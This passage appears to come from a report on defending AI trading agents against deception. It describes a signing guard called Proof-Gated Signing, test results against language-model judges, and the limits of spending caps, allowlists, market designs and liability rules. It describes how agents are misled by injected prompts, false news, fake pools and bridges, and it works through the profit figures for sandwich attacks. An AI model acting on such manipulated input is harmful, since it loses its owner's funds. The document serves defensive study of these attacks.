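| Sandwich attack | Enforced minimum result, or a market that hides or batches orders | Losses within the tolerance, and orders that outsiders can predict |
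| Purchase based on false news | Confirmation from another source, or a limit on position size | False reports that several sources repeat |

### How Proof-Gated Signing works

Ghosh tested several of these protections, and a guard that Ghosh designed called Proof-Gated Signing, on the same set of attacks. The guard holds the key that signs transactions, so the agent can propose anything, including a trade that an attacker has talked it into, but cannot sign.

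The owner first sets a policy. It lists the assets to track, the accounts the agent may pay and how much, and the contracts that may keep a token approval. It also limits how much value a trade can lose. In the tests, each transaction had to satisfy:

L ≤ 0.03V + $25

V is the value the wallet gives up in the trade, and L is the part it does not get back. Payments to approved recipients do not count as losses. Losses in one session could not total more than $5,000.

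The guard then takes four steps:

1. It runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the blockchain and records how the wallet's balances and approvals would change.
2. It refuses the transaction if money would go to an unapproved personal account, an untrusted contract would keep an approval, a contract that the wallet owns would change hands, or a token without a known price would move.
3. It uses a solver, a program that determines whether any set of numbers meets given conditions, to look for prices at which the trade would break the loss limit. The tests let each price differ from its quoted value by up to 0.5%. If the solver finds such prices, the guard refuses and shows them to the agent as the reason.
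4. It sets minimum results, normally 99% of what the wallet received in the simulation. The solver must prove that every outcome meeting these minimums also satisfies the policy. If it cannot, the guard raises the minimums to 100% and tries again, and refuses if that fails too.

The signed transaction includes the minimums. The wallet, itself a smart contract, compares balances before and after the trade and cancels everything if the trade misses any minimum. The trade therefore either meets the proven limits or does not happen, even if the blockchain changes after a check, for example because another trader buys first or a pool's owner replaces its code.

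For example, suppose an agent spends 12,000 USDC in a pool that holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC and charges a 0.3% fee. The simulation shows 5.946 ETH arriving, so with the 1% tolerance the minimum is 5.887 ETH. Receiving that minimum at the least favourable prices would mean a loss of $345, which is below the $387 limit, so the guard signs. A 20,000 USDC order moves the price more. Its worst-case loss with the same tolerance is $652, which is above its $628 limit, so the guard would sign only if the trade had to deliver the full simulated amount.

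The proof depends on what the owner supplies. It assumes that the price data are accurate to within the stated range, that the tracked tokens report their balances correctly, and that the agent has no other way to use the key. It does not cover permissions that a wallet grants by signing a message outside a transaction.

### Results against a list, a simulation and a language model

Ghosh built 140 attacks and 120 legitimate tasks on a test blockchain. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 60 of the attacks and 60 of the legitimate tasks. It saw the agent's task and the decoded transaction. In a second version, it also saw the simulated result.

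| Guard | Attacks stopped (of 140) | Legitimate tasks passed (of 120) | Attacks stopped in subset (of 60) | Legitimate tasks passed in subset (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of permitted contracts and recipients | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Simulation and policy check, without enforced minimums | 81 | 117 | 41 | 58 |
| Language model as judge | – | – | 35 | 51 |
| Language model with simulation | – | – | 35 | 59 |
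| Proof-Gated Signing | 131 | 117 | 56 | 58 |

The enforced minimums account for the whole difference between Proof-Gated Signing and the simulation alone. In 50 of the attacks, something changed between the check and the trade, and the simulation missed all of them. In ten of these, the agent paid an approved recipient in a token whose creator then raised its transfer fee. The wallet sent the intended amount, but the recipient would have received 10–70% of it. Ghosh's first draft missed this attack. An independent audit found the flaw, and the final version also checks what the recipient receives.

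Without a simulation, the language model stopped all five ordinary sandwich attacks in the subset because it noticed beforehand that the trades would accept as little as zero in return. But it approved every deposit into a fake bridge, the attack that had also fooled both of Ghosh's wallet agents. The simulation helped it recognise fake pools. However, when a pool's owner changed the code after the check, the model stopped none of the five attacks with the simulation, compared with three without it, apparently because the simulation's clean result led it to approve them. These results come from one model that reviewed transactions in batches of about 48, so another model or a different prompt might do better.

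Proof-Gated Signing wrongly refused three trades, each worth more than $100,000 in a small pool. They actually cost 2.2–2.6%, within the 3% limit, but could have exceeded it at the least favourable prices. A check took a median of 0.16 seconds on a local test network, which is negligible for an agent that trades every few minutes but could matter to one racing for a place in the next block. The wallet's extra work raised the median network fee by 46%, or $0.10 to $3.08 per transaction at the fee levels Ghosh considered.

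Ghosh designed both the guard and the attacks, so the 93.6% success rate does not predict how the guard would perform against real attackers. The comparison of attack types is more useful because it shows which mechanism stopped each type.

### A permitted trade that loses money

All nine attacks that got past Proof-Gated Signing used a pool that paid slightly less than a fair price. Each trade lost about 1.8%, which the policy allowed because honest trades in small pools can cost as much. A misled agent traded there 20 to 30 times. Only the session budget limited the losses, which were $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard. The budget resets each session, so an attacker who could keep misleading the agent could take a similar amount in each one.

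The guard would not react to a purchase made at a fair price but based on false information. Suppose an agent reads an invented report and buys $12,000 of ETH at the market price. The pool is genuine, the wallet receives the expected amount, and the signature is valid. If the price falls 10% after others discover that the report was false, the agent loses $1,200 without breaking any rule. The policy cannot detect this loss because it only compares what the wallet gave and received at the time of the trade. Protection has to come earlier, when the agent evaluates the news. Dividing that work among several agents helped in some experiments but not in others.

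### What limits cost an agent that trades freely

Algithami points out that anyone who can sign with a wallet's private key controls its assets, whereas web services normally issue keys with limited powers. Smart-contract wallets can provide similar limits by letting an agent spend only up to a set amount, use only certain contracts or act only until a certain time, as chosen by the owner.

A spending limit caps a loss from any cause, but it applies to good and bad trades alike. An attacker can get around a limit on each payment by repeating requests that stay below it, while legitimate trading gradually uses up a limit on the total. In Ghosh's test of five sessions, each with 40 legitimate transactions, the $5,000 loss budget ran out in three sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. An agent trading every five minutes would reach that point in two to three hours. A larger budget would let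 the agent keep trading but would also let an attacker take more.

A list of permitted contracts makes the agent miss opportunities. In Ghosh's tests, the list blocked 20 of 120 legitimate tasks, including all ten trades in an honest pool that the owner had not listed. An agent that looks for new tokens would miss many more. The DXRG tournament avoided this problem only because its organiser chose every token in advance.

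Proof-Gated Signing has a similar limitation, because it rejects tokens without a known price. The only price for a new token may come from the pool its creator set up, and the creator can set it to almost anything. The guard is therefore much better suited to agents that trade established assets than to those that buy memecoins.

Permissions that expire give an attacker less time to abuse a forgotten approval, but the time limit has to be short. According to CertiK's block numbers, the theft from the sandwich bot Jaredfromsubway came less than an hour after approvals began to stay open, so a one-day expiry would not have prevented it. A smart-contract wallet can instead grant an approval, trade and cancel the approval in a single transaction. The agent then has to approve each trade separately, which adds to the network fee. Ghosh's guard refused all 20 attacks that relied on an approval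 left open to an untrusted contract.

Human confirmation can stop an unusual payment that fits within every numerical limit, but it removes much of the reason for using an agent. An agent that decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, many of them while its owner is asleep. The price may also change before the owner responds. Confirmation is more practical for rare actions, such as paying a new recipient or raising a limit. It is weak against false news because the owner may believe the same report.

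Brokerage accounts combine these limits. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says a connected agent can trade only in a dedicated account, although it can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's accounts. Finder reports that agents can buy shares, options and crypto but cannot transfer crypto. The transfer restriction would prevent a theft like the one from Grok's wallet, but not a purchase based on an invented story. Customers can let the agent trade without confirmation. Robinhood says the agent provides any preview, so a deceived agent might misrepresent the trade. Customers can also disconnect an agent with one tap, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading*, but they must first notice that something is wrong.

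### Protecting orders from sandwich attacks

An enforced minimum on the amount a trade must return limits sandwich losses on any blockchain. In Ghosh's tests, the misled agent had set its own minimum to zero, but the guard replaced it with a higher one and stopped all ten ordinary sandwich attacks. In ten more tests, the attacker could read the guard's minimums and buy as much as they allowed. This attacker took between $13,300 and $32,300 each time without the guard, but found no profitable attack with the guard in place.

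This result depends on the size of the order and the pool. The 12,000 USDC order in the earlier example leaves the full 1% tolerance open, and an attacker who used all of it could earn about $60 after pool fees. The 20,000 USDC order would be safer because the guard would allow no tolerance, but any small purchase by an ordinary trader would cancel the order.

Markets can also prevent sandwich attacks by changing how they process orders. Three designs do this without relying on each trader to set good limits. Hiding an order this way should help more than randomizing its timing or size, which hides only part of a pattern.

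A batch auction collects orders over a short period and executes them together at one price, so an attacker cannot buy before the victim and sell after it within the batch. Suppose an agent's 20,000 USDC order and an attacker's 10,000 USDC order reach the pool of 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC in the same batch. Ignoring fees, both pay 2,030 USDC per ETH. If the attacker also sold in that batch, the sale would execute at the same price as its purchase and earn nothing.

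The attacker could still sell in the next batch. If nobody else traded, it would earn about 99 USDC, half the profit from an ordinary sandwich attack. Pool fees would take about 60 USDC of that, and other traders would probably compete to sell at the raised price. Charging everyone the pool's closing price would remove this profit, but the agent would pay about twice the usual price impact. The agent also has to wait for the batch to close.

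An encrypted waiting area hides the contents of orders until the network has fixed their sequence. In a typical design, several operators each hold part of the decryption key, and enough of them must cooperate to open the orders. An attacker who bribed enough operators could read the orders early. Encryption may also leave the sender and time visible, which can be enough to guess what an agent with regular habits is trading. In a simulation by Fábrega and colleagues, an attacker profited from a fund's predictable trades without seeing any orders. If the operators fail to release the key in time, the trade is delayed.

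The third approach is to process transactions in order of arrival, which prevents attackers from buying an earlier place but rewards fast connections. Heimbach and colleagues' counts provide a partial test of this rule. They found persistent attackers on Tron, which uses the rule but keeps its queue public, and none on Arbitrum, which hides waiting orders from the public. The difference suggests that hiding orders matters more than the rule, although the two networks differ in many other ways. Hidden orders can still leak through the companies that handle them.

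If transactions were ordered randomly, an attacker with two transactions would have a one-in-six chance that they land on either side of a victim's. The attacker could improve those odds by sending many copies, unless fees made this too expensive.

Heimbach and colleagues did not count attacks on batch auctions or encrypted waiting areas. The calculations above show how much a batch auction should help in one simple pool, but they don't measure what it has saved traders in practice.

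### Who pays when an agent is deceived

Finder's review found that the platforms' terms make customers bear the losses. Robinhood states, "You assume all risk for trades executed by AI agents". According to Finder, the broker Webull provides its tools "as is" and makes customers solely responsible for checking the details of every order before execution, which is hard to do when an agent trades while its owner sleeps.

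Such terms do not settle what the law requires. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) notes that an agent that recommends or makes trades may be giving investment advice under US law. If so, the agent's developer, the platform that runs it or the firm that licenses it to customers could legally count as the adviser. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) might decide this case by case through enforcement, and the resulting lawsuits could take years.

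In a letter dated 23 June 2026, seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the SEC whether a broker's duties change when a customer brings an outside agent, including the duties to act in the customer's best interest and to seek the best available price (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser, and what liability developers bear. Other questions covered specific protections, such as limits on funding and order size, and whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on injected prompts, manipulated information or social media rumours.

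The members requested answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August, although it noted that the SEC had spoken about AI in finance more generally. The SEC's chairman, Atkins (2026), emphasised flexibility in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, praising the agency's approach to electronic trading in the 1990s, when it let new trading systems register as brokers instead of meeting the full requirements for an exchange.

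The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, holds that existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. Its *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026) adds no requirements for agents. Separate FINRA guidance, *GenAI*, suggests that firms consider human oversight, records of what agents do, and controls on their actions. Both documents address AI that brokers use in their own business, and neither resolves who is responsible when a customer connects an outside agent and someone deceives it.

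British regulators have been more explicit about companies that supply agents. The Financial Conduct Authority published *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms remain responsible for complying with the rules when another company supplies their AI. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and what liabilities this could create. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that technology companies may need authorisation once their agents move money or make investment decisions, even if they call themselves technology providers. These expectations clarify which companies a regulator can hold to account, but they do not guarantee a refund to a customer whose agent acted on false information.

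FAIR Canada, an investor advocacy group, would go further and hold brokers responsible for the actions of AI tools on their platforms, including tools that customers connect themselves (Friesen, 2026, *Who answers for an AI trade that goes wrong*). A broker can enforce order limits and halt an account, and liability would give it a reason to do both. But a broker cannot see everything an outside agent has read, and customers might take greater risks if someone else covered their losses. Shared liability could reduce that risk-taking, for example by making the broker pay only if it failed to enforce a limit the customer had set. Shared liability still would not help users whose agents trade from their own crypto wallets, where there may be no broker to make a claim against.
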